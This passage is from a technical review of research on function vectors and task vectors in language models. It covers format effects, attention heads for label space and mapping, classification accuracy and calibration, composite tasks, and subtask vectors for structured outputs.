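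The ordinary sentences described earlier lack the demonstrations' format, yet GPT-J with the antonym vector gave the right antonym between 46.0% and 67.7% of the time, depending on the sentence. However, GPT-J with an injected vector doesn't always stop at the end of the answer. In one example with the French vector, it translated "link" as *lien* and then began to translate the prompt's own sentence into French. The vector conveyed the language of the answer but not that the answer should be one word followed by a line break, which demonstrations would have shown.

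### From open-ended questions to multiple choice

All of those templates still require the model to write the answer itself. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the format much more. They wrote prompts for seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals, in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice in English. A multiple-choice prompt lists four options, and the model answers with a letter in brackets. The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open model family.

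Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of format were very similar across all seven relations, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Format thus seems to affect the direction of a function vector more than the relation does.

However, within one format, the antonym and plural vectors can differ only slightly in direction and still make the model do different things. Opiełka and colleagues find that function vectors reliably represent the relation within a format. Their vectors also differ from Todd and colleagues' in ways that could raise the similarity. Each comes from a single prompt, and the vectors behind the 0.90 figure sum the outputs of only five heads.

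Injection shows what the format information does. Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with three examples of one relation, say antonyms, followed by two translations from English to French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B preferred the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats:

- The vector from English open-ended prompts raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
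- The vector from French prompts raised "su" and "dou" by 31 and 27 points. These are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, both French for "sweet".
- The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised an opening bracket by 53 points, and no antonym was among the five tokens that gained most.

Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards the French translation almost as strongly as the French vectors did, although the host prompt contained no Spanish. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the vectors contain a general signal for "foreign language" rather than one for French. The examples in the host prompt presumably determine which language the model uses.

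Function vectors therefore contain a good deal of format information as well as the mapping, but the format comes from the prompts used for extraction and may be wrong for the prompt that receives the vector. Todd and colleagues' main comparison used the same template for extraction and injection, so a format mismatch can't explain the low accuracy on queries without examples. Either the format information in the vector is incomplete, or later layers make better use of it when they can also attend to examples.

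Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation the same way in every format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and checked whether prompts with the same relation produced more similar outputs, whatever their format. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads into what they call concept vectors. These heads mostly differ from the function-vector heads. The two top-20 lists share no heads in Llama 3.1 70B, and at most four in any of the four models.

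The concept vectors transferred better. With "salty", they raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points from all three formats. But they had hardly any effect on bare queries, and seem to help only when the prompt already contains examples of the relation. So some task information lies outside the function-vector heads and depends less on format. Adding this information to a bare query doesn't fill the gap, at least not as a single summed vector.

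### Vectors from written instructions

An instruction such as "Map country names to their capitals" describes the mapping without showing any answers. Davidson and colleagues used such instructions to extract a second kind of function vector. They had a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write the instructions and kept the five that worked best for each task. To find the important heads, they replaced the shuffled-label prompts in Todd and colleagues' causal test with uninformative text of similar length and probability. This text was a random string of tokens, a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task.

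In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%, but they did poorly in shuffled-label prompts. This counts against the idea that shuffled demonstrations help mainly by supplying a missing format, because instruction vectors should then have gained even more from them. The vectors may be too weak to outweigh ten misleading pairs, or they may work best in prompts that resemble those used to choose their attention heads, as Davidson and colleagues' explanation suggests.

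Instructions and demonstrations work about equally well as prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, averaged 85.1% with the five best instructions and 84.6% with ten demonstrations. But the task vectors from the two kinds of prompt come from largely different attention heads. The two kinds share only seven of their 20 most influential heads in the two Llama-3.2-3B models, and four in the two Llama-3.1-8B models.

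Injecting the instruction and demonstration vectors together gave higher accuracy than injecting either alone in three of the four models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely. The instruction vector may therefore add information that the demonstration vector lacks. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. The advantage of two different vectors was clearer when Davidson and colleagues chose the best layer for each model. They leave open how much of that advantage is due to new information.

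Davidson and colleagues dropped six classification tasks because the generated instructions often failed to specify the output format, which demonstrations make obvious. Two of these tasks, naming an athlete's sport and labelling a film review, are also among the four on which GPT-J's function vector had little effect at any layer. Perhaps the vector, like the instructions, doesn't make clear which answers are allowed. The other two failures, synonyms and lower-casing a letter, don't fit this explanation, so it can explain only part of the problem.

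### Heads for the label space and heads for the mapping

If the label space and the mapping are separate, different attention heads might convey them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning* looks for such heads in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using eight-demonstration prompts from seven classification datasets. The method uses the fact that a model scores each possible next token $y$ by taking the dot product of the token's output vector $w_y$ with the final hidden state. A head whose output $a$ points towards the labels' output vectors therefore makes those labels more likely.

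The task-recognition score measures how much of a head's output lies in the space spanned by the output vectors of all the labels:

$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P_Y\, a \rVert$$

$P_Y$ is the projection onto that space. The task-learning score measures how strongly the output favours the correct label $y^*$ over the others, relative to the recognition score:

$$\text{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{y' \neq y^*} \; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P_Y\, a \rVert}$$

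A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally scores high on task recognition and zero on task learning. The top 3% of heads on each score form the task-recognition and task-learning groups, which overlap little.

Disabling each group of heads has the expected effect in Llama-3-8B. With all heads active, the model almost always answers with one of the labels. Without the task-recognition heads, it does so only about 20% of the time, and accuracy collapses. Without the task-learning heads, accuracy falls by about 30%, but the share of answers that are valid labels falls by only about 10%. The model still usually gives one of the possible answers, but it chooses the wrong one more often.

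The result for the task-recognition heads is partly built into the method, since the score selects heads that promote the labels. Changing the demonstrations is a more independent check. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which leaves no mapping to learn, disabling the task-learning heads made almost no difference. When they swapped the labels, so that good reviews counted as negative, disabling these heads raised accuracy. Both results suggest that the task-learning heads pick up the mapping from the prompt.

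When the researchers replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary digits, disabling the task-recognition heads had little effect. They take this as evidence that the two groups of heads are independent. But if the task-recognition heads read whatever label space the demonstrations use, they should have mattered for "0" and "1" as well. The heads found with the original labels may be more closely tied to the meaning of those words than the name "task recognition" suggests.

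Vectors built from the task-recognition heads usually work much better on bare queries than those from the task-learning heads. The researchers conclude that bare queries mainly lack the label space, but averaging could also explain the result. The task-learning heads attend mostly to the query, so their output should differ between a good review and a bad one. The injected vector averages these outputs over 50 prompts with different queries, which should cancel much of what distinguishes one label from another. Task-learning vectors could therefore fail even if the heads themselves convey the mapping well.

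The pattern changes when there is no fixed set of answers. In one test, models had to write short positive or negative film reviews, which a GPT model rated for sentiment and coherence. In most models, injecting vectors from the task-learning heads led to the highest ratings. In Yi-34B, injecting vectors led to a lower average rating than using no vector.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning* treats task vectors as mainly a form of task recognition. Todd and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite, because a vector that conveyed only the label space would add little to a shuffled-label prompt, which already contains the labels. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. In sentiment classification, a model that knows the two possible labels must still judge each review to choose between them. When the task is to name a country's capital, the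 label space and the query together almost determine the answer, so a fixed vector can appear to convey a mapping when it mostly specifies what kind of word to retrieve.

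## Classification decisions and calibrated probabilities

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) compares several kinds of injected vector on eight text classification datasets. It tests five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and averages each result over five random sets of up to 30 demonstrations, with equal numbers for each label.

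Their scoring considers only the labels that the task allows, the set $\mathcal{C}$. They divide the model's probability for each of these labels by the total for all of them, and the label with the highest result counts as the model's answer. If the most likely next token after a film review is "great", but "positive" is more likely than "negative", the answer is "positive". Answers outside the label space therefore can't lower accuracy. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

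| Dataset (number of labels) | Bare query | Function vector | Task vector | Linear task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics (4) | 75.00 | 76.16 | 81.36 | 82.84 | 87.16 |
| DBPedia, kinds of entity (14) | 69.00 | 69.44 | 83.24 | 93.36 | 97.68 |
| HateSpeech18, hate or neutral (2) | 60.60 | 63.00 | 67.64 | 70.44 | 74.32 |
| MR, film reviews (2) | 82.20 | 83.24 | 83.48 | 88.68 | 94.52 |
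| SST-2, film reviews (2) | 86.80 | 87.32 | 87.88 | 90.08 | 94.20 |
| SST-5, film reviews (5) | 25.60 | 26.20 | 34.76 | 38.20 | 48.32 |
| Subj, objective or subjective (2) | 59.20 | 59.52 | 61.12 | 67.16 | 85.96 |
| TREC, types of question (5) | 49.40 | 69.12 | 66.48 | 72.88 | 79.08 |
| Average | 63.48 | 66.75 | 70.75 | 75.46 | 82.66 |

The linear task vector is Kwon and colleagues' own method, which calculates a different vector for each query. For the function vector, the averages give a recovery ratio of

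$$R = \frac{66.75 - 63.48}{82.66 - 63.48} = \frac{3.27}{19.18} \approx 17\%$$

The ratio is about 38% for Hendel and colleagues' task vector and 62% for the linear task vector.

Even 17% overstates the function vector's typical recovery, because three quarters of its total gain comes from TREC. It recovers 66% of the few-shot gain on that dataset but less than 2% on DBPedia, and without TREC the overall ratio falls to about 5%. In the other four models, the function vector recovers between 3% and 10% on average, compared with 35–43% for the task vector and 61–85% for the linear task vector. On the MR film reviews, the function vector lowers the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 68.0% to 59.0%.

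TREC may be easier than DBPedia because the bare model has a simpler fault there. If Llama-3.1-8B chose one of the five question types far too often, a vector could raise accuracy a lot just by reducing that bias. Sorting DBPedia's descriptions into 14 categories probably requires more. Results for each label would test this explanation.

The restricted scoring gives the model no information about what the labels are. On Subj, the bare prompt contains only a sentence followed by "Label:", so nothing in it suggests that the task is to separate opinion from fact. A vector could fail there because it doesn't convey which property of the text to judge, which would be a problem with the mapping from text to label more than with the label space.

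### Default settings

Kwon and colleagues ran the competing methods largely with default settings, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. They built every function vector from ten heads, the number that Todd and colleagues used for GPT-J, but Todd and colleagues used more for larger models (20 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Llama 2 13B). Kwon and colleagues did choose the injection layer using 32 labelled examples, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to be the main problem. When they increased the data to the same 256 training queries for every method, the function vector's average on Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 66.75% to 67.00%.

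Default settings matter much more for the method in *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024), which adds averaged attention and perceptron outputs at every layer. The original method fits the strength of these additions on labelled examples, but Kwon and colleagues' main comparison used the initial values. In a separate test they fitted the strengths as well:

- On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy rose from 66.42% to 71.83%, which raises the recovery ratio from 15% to 44%.
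- On Llama 2 7B, it rose from 62.61% to 77.25%, which is higher than with the linear task vector (71.19%) and even with the demonstrations (75.94%).

The function vector's 17% is likewise a result for one standard configuration, and a search over strengths and numbers of heads might raise it.

The Llama 2 7B result also shows that injection can exceed few-shot accuracy. The strengths are fitted using labelled examples beyond the demonstrations, and they can correct faults that remain with the demonstrations alone. When *Implicit In-context Learning* applied its method on top of a few-shot prompt, average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 75.21% to 81.96%.

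### Moving the threshold

Some of the difficulty with classification follows from simple algebra, at least when the vector enters at the last layer. There the score of label $c$ for query $x$ is $w_c \cdot h(x)$, where $w_c$ is the label's output vector and $h(x)$ the final hidden state. After the softmax, the log-odds between labels $a$ and $b$ are the difference between their scores. Adding a constant vector $v$ gives

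$$\log \frac{P(a \mid x, v)}{P(b \mid x, v)} = (w_a - w_b) \cdot \big(h(x) + v\big) = \log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} + (w_a - w_b) \cdot v$$

The last term doesn't contain $x$, so the log-odds of every query move by the same amount. (Models usually rescale the hidden state just before this step. A vector added before the rescaling would cause a shift that varies somewhat between queries.)

Suppose the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" are 3 and 1 for two good reviews, and 2 and 0.5 for two bad ones. The model labels all four positive and gets half of them right. Subtracting 0.75 from each makes the last one negative, so three labels are now correct. No constant can make all four correct, because subtracting one only moves the threshold between the labels, and the bad review at 2 scores above the good review at 1.

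Moving the threshold can still help a great deal. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) showed that GPT-3 was strongly biased towards some labels whatever the query. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong et al., 2025) lists the three causes that Zhao and colleagues identified: models over-predict the label that occurs most often in the demonstrations, the label that occurs last, and labels that are common words in general.

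Zhao and colleagues measured the preference by running the prompt with an empty query. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) describes their correction as dividing each label's probability by its probability on the empty query. If $\bar p_a$ and $\bar p_b$ are the empty-query probabilities of labels $a$ and $b$, the log-odds change by $-\log(\bar p_a / \bar p_b)$, which is again a constant shift.

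This correction raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on AG News from 61.0% to 85.9% with four demonstrations, and from 43.9% to 73.9% with none. On TREC, the uncorrected model scored 47.4% with no demonstrations and 45.6% with eight. The correction raised the eight-demonstration score to 66.9%. A constant vector added at the last layer could in principle produce gains of this size on a query without demonstrations, even though it contains no information about how to rank the inputs.

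Gundem and colleagues prove that many such corrections only move the decision threshold, and propose a method that also multiplies each label's log-odds by a learned factor. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct on SST-5 with eight demonstrations, their method raised accuracy to 44%, from 25% with the earlier corrections. They attribute the gain to a negative factor, which reverses the order of the inputs. Even with real demonstrations, then, a model can rank inputs so badly that no threshold works well.

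### Making the shift depend on the query

Kwon and colleagues tested a constant vector at the last layer, computed as the average difference between the final hidden states of 256 queries with and without demonstrations. Average accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.48% without the vector to 55.72% with it.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the vector has to depend on the query. The algebra partly supports this, but 55.72% isn't the best a constant vector can do, since a zero vector is also constant and would give 63.48%. They chose their constant to bring the hidden states closer on average, which doesn't guarantee a good threshold.

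The linear task vector uses the same data but replaces the constant with a matrix $W$, so that the vector for query $x$ is $W h(x)$. With $h_{\text{few}}(x)$ for the final state when the demonstrations are in the prompt, the method finds

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \; \sum_{j=1}^{256} \big\lVert h_{\text{few}}(x_j) - h(x_j) - W h(x_j) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

The second term keeps the entries of $W$ small, because 256 queries are too few to determine the whole matrix. Solving for $W$ requires no gradient descent, and the 256 queries need no labels. Running a new query then takes one matrix multiplication at the last layer.

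With this vector, the log-odds become

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot \big(h(x) + W h(x)\big) = \big[(I + W)^\top (w_a - w_b)\big] \cdot h(x)$$

The model in effect compares the two labels along a new direction in the hidden state, which can change how the inputs are ranked. The bare query's final state must therefore contain much of the information needed to classify the text, although the model's own output vectors extract it poorly. On DBPedia, the linear task vector recovers 85% of the few-shot gain. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the average over all eight datasets from 75.21% to 77.74%, and a 16-layer network raised it to 79.36%, so part of the remaining gap exists because the map is restricted to be linear.

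Unlike the other task vectors, though, the linear task vector is a matrix that computes a vector from the query. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has almost 17 million entries. Its success shows that a simple function of the query can reproduce much of the demonstrations' effect, but not that a single fixed vector could.

### Injection in the middle layers

A fixed vector can have different effects on different queries if it enters at a middle layer. Let $F_x$ stand for everything that the remaining layers do to the last token's state while they process query $x$. The change in the log-odds is then

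$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot \big[F_x(h_\ell(x) + v) - F_x(h_\ell(x))\big]$$

If $F_x$ were the same linear function for every query, this would again be a constant. But the remaining layers' perceptrons and attention heads are nonlinear, and the heads also read the query's other tokens. For example, a later head computes its query vector from a state that now includes $v$. Ignoring normalisation, its attention score for token $j$ changes by $(W_Q v) \cdot k_j$, which can be large for "gripping" or "dull" and small for "film". The same vector could therefore make the head attend to whichever evaluative word a review contains.

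Overwriting the hidden state also depends on these later layers. If Hendel and colleagues' method were applied at the last layer, it would replace every query's final state with the same vector, so the model would give every query the same answer.

Injecting a task vector at a middle layer allows its effect to depend on the query, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) tested an averaged task vector on a knowledge task and a two-way categorisation task. On the knowledge task, vectors from three or more demonstrations matched the accuracy of real demonstrations. On the categorisation task, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that this task has no such vector. The vector was averaged over all test samples, so a hidden state from a single prompt might still have conveyed the rule.

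Hendel and colleagues' method can also work very well on classification. On SST-2, Kwon and colleagues found that the task vector raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 54.80% to 93.76%, which is 98% of the few-shot gain. The bare model's accuracy was so close to 50% that it may have chosen the same label almost every time. If so, most of the improvement might come from a better threshold, but accuracy alone can't distinguish that from a better ranking.

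### Distance from the few-shot predictions

Kwon and colleagues also measure how closely the probabilities with a vector match those with demonstrations. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. Averaged over queries, the distance is

$$d = \operatorname*{mean}_{x} \; \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} P_{\text{few-shot}}(c \mid x) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{few-shot}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{vector}}(c \mid x)}$$

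Suppose that the demonstrations give "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, while the vector gives 0.55 and 0.45. Both answers are "positive", so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the divergence is

$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.55} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.45} \approx 0.443 - 0.150 \approx 0.29 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The opposite can happen too. If the demonstrations give 0.55 and 0.45 while the vector gives 0.45 and 0.55, the answers differ but the divergence is only 0.02 nats.

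The two measures usually agree. Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of extracting a vector on two models and four datasets, with 20 random sets of demonstrations each. Smaller divergence correlated with higher accuracy throughout, and most of the correlation coefficients were stronger than −0.6. Some correlation is expected because a vector with zero divergence would give exactly the few-shot answers. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the linear task vector was slightly less accurate on SST-2 than the method from *Implicit In-context Learning* (90.08% against 90.80%), even though it had the smallest divergence on all eight datasets.

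The divergence is useful because it requires no labelled test data and can reveal differences that barely show up in accuracy. When Kwon and colleagues fitted the linear task vector on 256 queries instead of 128, the divergence fell from 0.178 to 0.147, while accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

However, a vector that matches few-shot predictions also reproduces their mistakes. In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues fitted a version of the linear task vector so that Qwen-2.5-7B would imitate the few-shot predictions of Qwen-2.5-72B. Average accuracy rose from 73.57% to 80.00%. But on TREC, where the 72B model does worse with demonstrations than the 7B model, accuracy fell from 84.32% to 71.16%.

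### Calibration

A low divergence doesn't mean that a model's probabilities are reliable. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with a confidence of 90% are correct nine times out of ten. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) applies the usual measure, the expected calibration error, to few-shot prompts. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence:

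$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

If a model answers 60 queries with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, the gap in that bin is 0.1. If it answers another 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, there is no gap. The expected calibration error weights each gap by the bin's share of the queries, so here it is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. It does not measure how well a model ranks inputs. On a balanced dataset, a model that gave both labels a probability of 50% for every review would have an error of zero, even though its probabilities would not distinguish one review from another.

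Whether the vector in the earlier example is badly calibrated depends on how often "positive" is correct. Suppose that, for some group of reviews, the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.9 with the demonstrations and 0.55 with the vector. If "positive" is correct for 90% of these reviews, the demonstrations give well-calibrated confidence and the vector makes it far too low. If "positive" is correct for only 55%, the vector gives well-calibrated confidence and the demonstrations make the model overconfident. The divergence is 0.29 nats in both cases.

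Few-shot probabilities often need correcting. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024) reports that with fewer than four demonstrations, accuracy and calibration error can both increase. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes a small network that compares a model's predictions on the demonstrations with their true labels, then adjusts the model's confidence on the query. The network considerably reduced expected calibration error, even on models and tasks it wasn't trained on. The method relies on labelled examples in the prompt, and a bare query with an injected vector has none.

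No one appears to have published a measurement of expected calibration error for function vectors or task vectors that replace demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues report accuracy and divergence, but not calibration. The closest experiment is in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), where Chung, Song and colleagues inject vectors while the demonstrations are still in the prompt. They measure the entropy of the resulting predictions, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over several answers, and test whether wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones.

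On AG News, a wrong answer from Llama 2 7B had higher entropy than a right one 84.3% of the time without injection and 85.0% of the time with a function vector. The vector hardly affected how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. But this test depends only on the order of the entropies, so a vector could make every answer far too confident without changing the score.

Chung and colleagues also flipped some of the demonstrations' labels, which should make the model less certain. In the two smaller Llama 2 models, entropy on AG News correlated less strongly with label noise when they used an averaged function vector than when they used a vector from the same prompt (0.668 against 0.746 in the 7B model). An averaged vector may lose some of the uncertainty that unreliable examples should cause. In Llama 2 70B, though, the correlation was slightly higher with the averaged vector.

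Work on other kinds of steering vector suggests that injection could affect calibration, although much of it concerns the confidence a model states in words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reduced calibration error by suppressing a direction associated with overconfidence, but the benefit usually levelled off or reversed beyond a moderate strength. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no single strength can calibrate a model's confidence on all questions, and choosing a strength for each question cut the error by a factor of four to seven. By contrast, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found that random directions generally had little effect.

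Researchers usually choose a function vector's layer and strength to maximize accuracy, which may not give the best calibration. A direct test would compare expected calibration error for bare queries, queries with the vector, and queries with demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues' experiments already produce the label probabilities needed, and the datasets include the correct labels.

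## Tasks made of several steps

Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model that has to name the capital of the last country can pick out France and then recall Paris. This task is composite because the answer has the form $g(f(x))$, where $f$ selects the last item and $g$ maps it to its capital. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses the same definition and studies tasks that a model completes in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. The word "France" never appears in the output, so if the model identifies France as an intermediate step, it must do so in its hidden states. It could instead find all five capitals first and then pick the last one.

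A composite task requires the model to take several steps to reach one answer without writing down the intermediate results. A long output can contain several answers that each need only one step, as when the model turns "fall, everybody, intact" into "rise, nobody, broken". In a chain of reasoning, the model writes an intermediate result, such as "the last country is France", and can read it back before it answers. Experiments on injected vectors rarely involve written reasoning, but they often mix composite tasks with long outputs.

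Even full demonstrations may work less well on composite tasks. A model can fail at $g(f(x))$ even though it can do $f$ and $g$ separately. Researchers call this the compositionality gap, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* reports one for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.

### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Todd and colleagues tested eight composite tasks that all start by selecting the last item of a list. For each task they extracted a function vector in the usual way, from prompts that demonstrate the whole task. They also composed a second vector from three simpler tasks. For capital cities, the sum is

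$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

On the list above, Last-Copy gives France, First-Capital gives Rome and First-Copy gives Italy. To see why the sum might work, suppose that each function vector consists of a part $s$ for which item to select and a part $t$ for what to do with it. Then

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = (s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

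The unwanted parts cancel, leaving "last" and "capital". This works only if the two parts are independent. If the model represents "capital" differently depending on which item it selects, the sum contains an error.

These are the results for GPT-J on all queries, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations:

| After selecting the last item | Ten-shot prompt | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
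|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Form the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Form the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |

Calculating the recovery ratio would also require the accuracy on bare lists without a vector. But when a vector does worse than the demonstrations, the ratio can't exceed the vector's accuracy divided by the few-shot accuracy. The extracted vector therefore recovers at most 20% of the few-shot gain on the past tense and 31% on plurals.

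### When extraction is at fault

On three tasks, the composed vector beats both the extracted vector and the prompt. The gap is clearest for capital cities, where the composed vector scores 60%, the extracted vector 15% and the prompt 32%. Because one fixed vector can make GPT-J do this composite task, the extracted vector's poor result can't be due to a limit on what a single vector can trigger. Both vectors come from the same ten heads, so these heads can evidently convey what the task requires, but their average output on prompts that demonstrate the full task doesn't convey it well.

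The demonstrations may be partly responsible. GPT-J answers only 32% of these prompts correctly. Todd and colleagues extract vectors only from prompts that the model gets right, but it may represent the task weakly even on those. The strength of the injected vector could also matter, because a sum of three vectors can be longer than the extracted vector.

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because selecting a word and transforming it rely on complementary mechanisms. But this doesn't explain why the composed vector does worse than the extracted one on French.

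When both vectors fail, as with the past tense and plurals, the cause is less clear. The demonstrations work very well on both tasks, so GPT-J can do the two steps together. The composed vector is made of extracted vectors, so extraction could still be the problem. It may also be that no fixed vector can trigger these tasks in GPT-J. The next section describes mappings where there are formal reasons to expect this.

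The second step alone may account for some of these failures. GPT-J's past-tense vector reached only 19.7% of few-shot accuracy on single words, almost the same as the 20% on lists, and its capitalisation vector reached about 70% on both. Adding the selection step seems to make no difference on these two tasks. Combining the steps does appear to cause extra difficulty on three other tasks, where the share fell from 47% to 31% for plurals, from 83% to 47% for capital cities, and from 48% to 8% for antonyms. The comparison is approximate because the single-word tests used only queries that the model answers correctly with demonstrations.

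Results from two larger models also count against a general limit on composite tasks:

| After selecting the last item | Llama 2 13B: prompt | Extracted | Composed | Llama 2 70B: prompt | Extracted | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym | 53% | 26% | 17% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalise the word | 94% | 63% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Name the country's capital | 86% | 73% | 37% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
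| Translate into French | 75% | 32% | 12% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Form the past tense | 96% | 22% | 24% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Form the plural | 89% | 43% | 53% | 98% | 69% | 69% |

In the 70B model, the extracted vector almost matches the demonstrations on the past tense and exceeds them on capital cities. Accuracy on French remains poor, but Todd and colleagues also report low accuracy in this model when the French vector is used only to translate single words. Composition is unreliable even on capital cities, since in the 13B model the composed vector is only half as accurate as the extracted one.

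Training a vector directly avoids extraction altogether. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, start from a vector $\theta$ and adjust it by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers to bare queries, which means minimising

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

for queries $x$ with known answers $y$. They trained one such learned task vector to translate English words into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum of the two made Llama-3.1-8B turn "actor" into *actrice*, the French for "actress". On this composite task, accuracy was well above that of both bare queries and demonstrations.

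French therefore doesn't always cause problems for composed vectors, although this task has no selection step and the model is different. The learned task vector is also trained on labelled examples and isn't restricted to what attention heads output when they process demonstrations. It can therefore show what an injected vector can trigger, but not what information the demonstrations supply.

### Several vectors for a long output

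Most function-vector experiments use tasks with answers of one or two words. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tried a much wider range in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, with 3,096 tasks adapted from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample answers. They applied Hendel and colleagues' method to Llama-3-8B, with seven examples of each task. Many of the tasks have no single correct answer, so another language model scored each output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

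Layer 15 of 32 worked best overall in a sample of 1,000 tasks, but the average correctness score there was still below 3. Results improved markedly at that layer for tasks whose instructions begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze". The choice of layer made little difference for "edit" and "describe".

In the successful examples, the vector made the model translate a sentence about a novel into French, classify "World Cup football results" as sports, and turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". In the failures, the model only repeated or reordered the input. Asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", it listed the words in different orders, whereas with demonstrations it labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal. It also repeated a sentence instead of naming each word's part of speech.

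The French translation is a full sentence, so length alone doesn't explain this pattern. The instruction "write in French" applies equally to every word of a translation, but to label a list, the model must switch between copying an item, labeling it and moving on to the next.

Tikhonov and colleagues examined this more closely by having a language model convert car descriptions into JSON, a structured text format. The output always gave the car's colour, city and model, in that order. As the language model wrote its output, they overwrote the hidden state of the current token with the state of a token from the last example's output. One car in the examples was in Berlin and the new car was in Sydney. The state at the colon just before "Berlin" made the language model produce "Sy", the beginning of "Sydney". That state therefore carried something like the instruction "now give the city",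 without making the language model repeat the example's city.

They then compared these subtask vectors with the usual single vector on 100 pairs of prompts and test descriptions. The figures are the average probabilities of the correct next token:

| Token to predict | No vector | Single vector at the arrow | Subtask vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
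| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Injecting the single vector makes practically no difference. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that the model uses several vectors during such a task, each specific to a subtask. The results for the new car's colour, city and model support this best, because these values differ from those in the example. The results for the fixed words "color", "city" and "model" are weaker evidence, since a hidden state just before "color" may simply contain a prediction of "color".

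The comparison also favours the subtask vectors, because each one acts immediately before the token it should help to predict, while the single vector must influence tokens much later in the output. Tikhonov and colleagues consider whether the single vector fails because noise obscures the information in it or because the information is elsewhere. The experiment shows that later tokens contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the arrow's state lacks it. It also covers only one model and one output structure. Converting a car description is closer to a task with a long output than to a composite task in Todd and colleagues' sense, because the language model can look up the colour, city and car's model independently.

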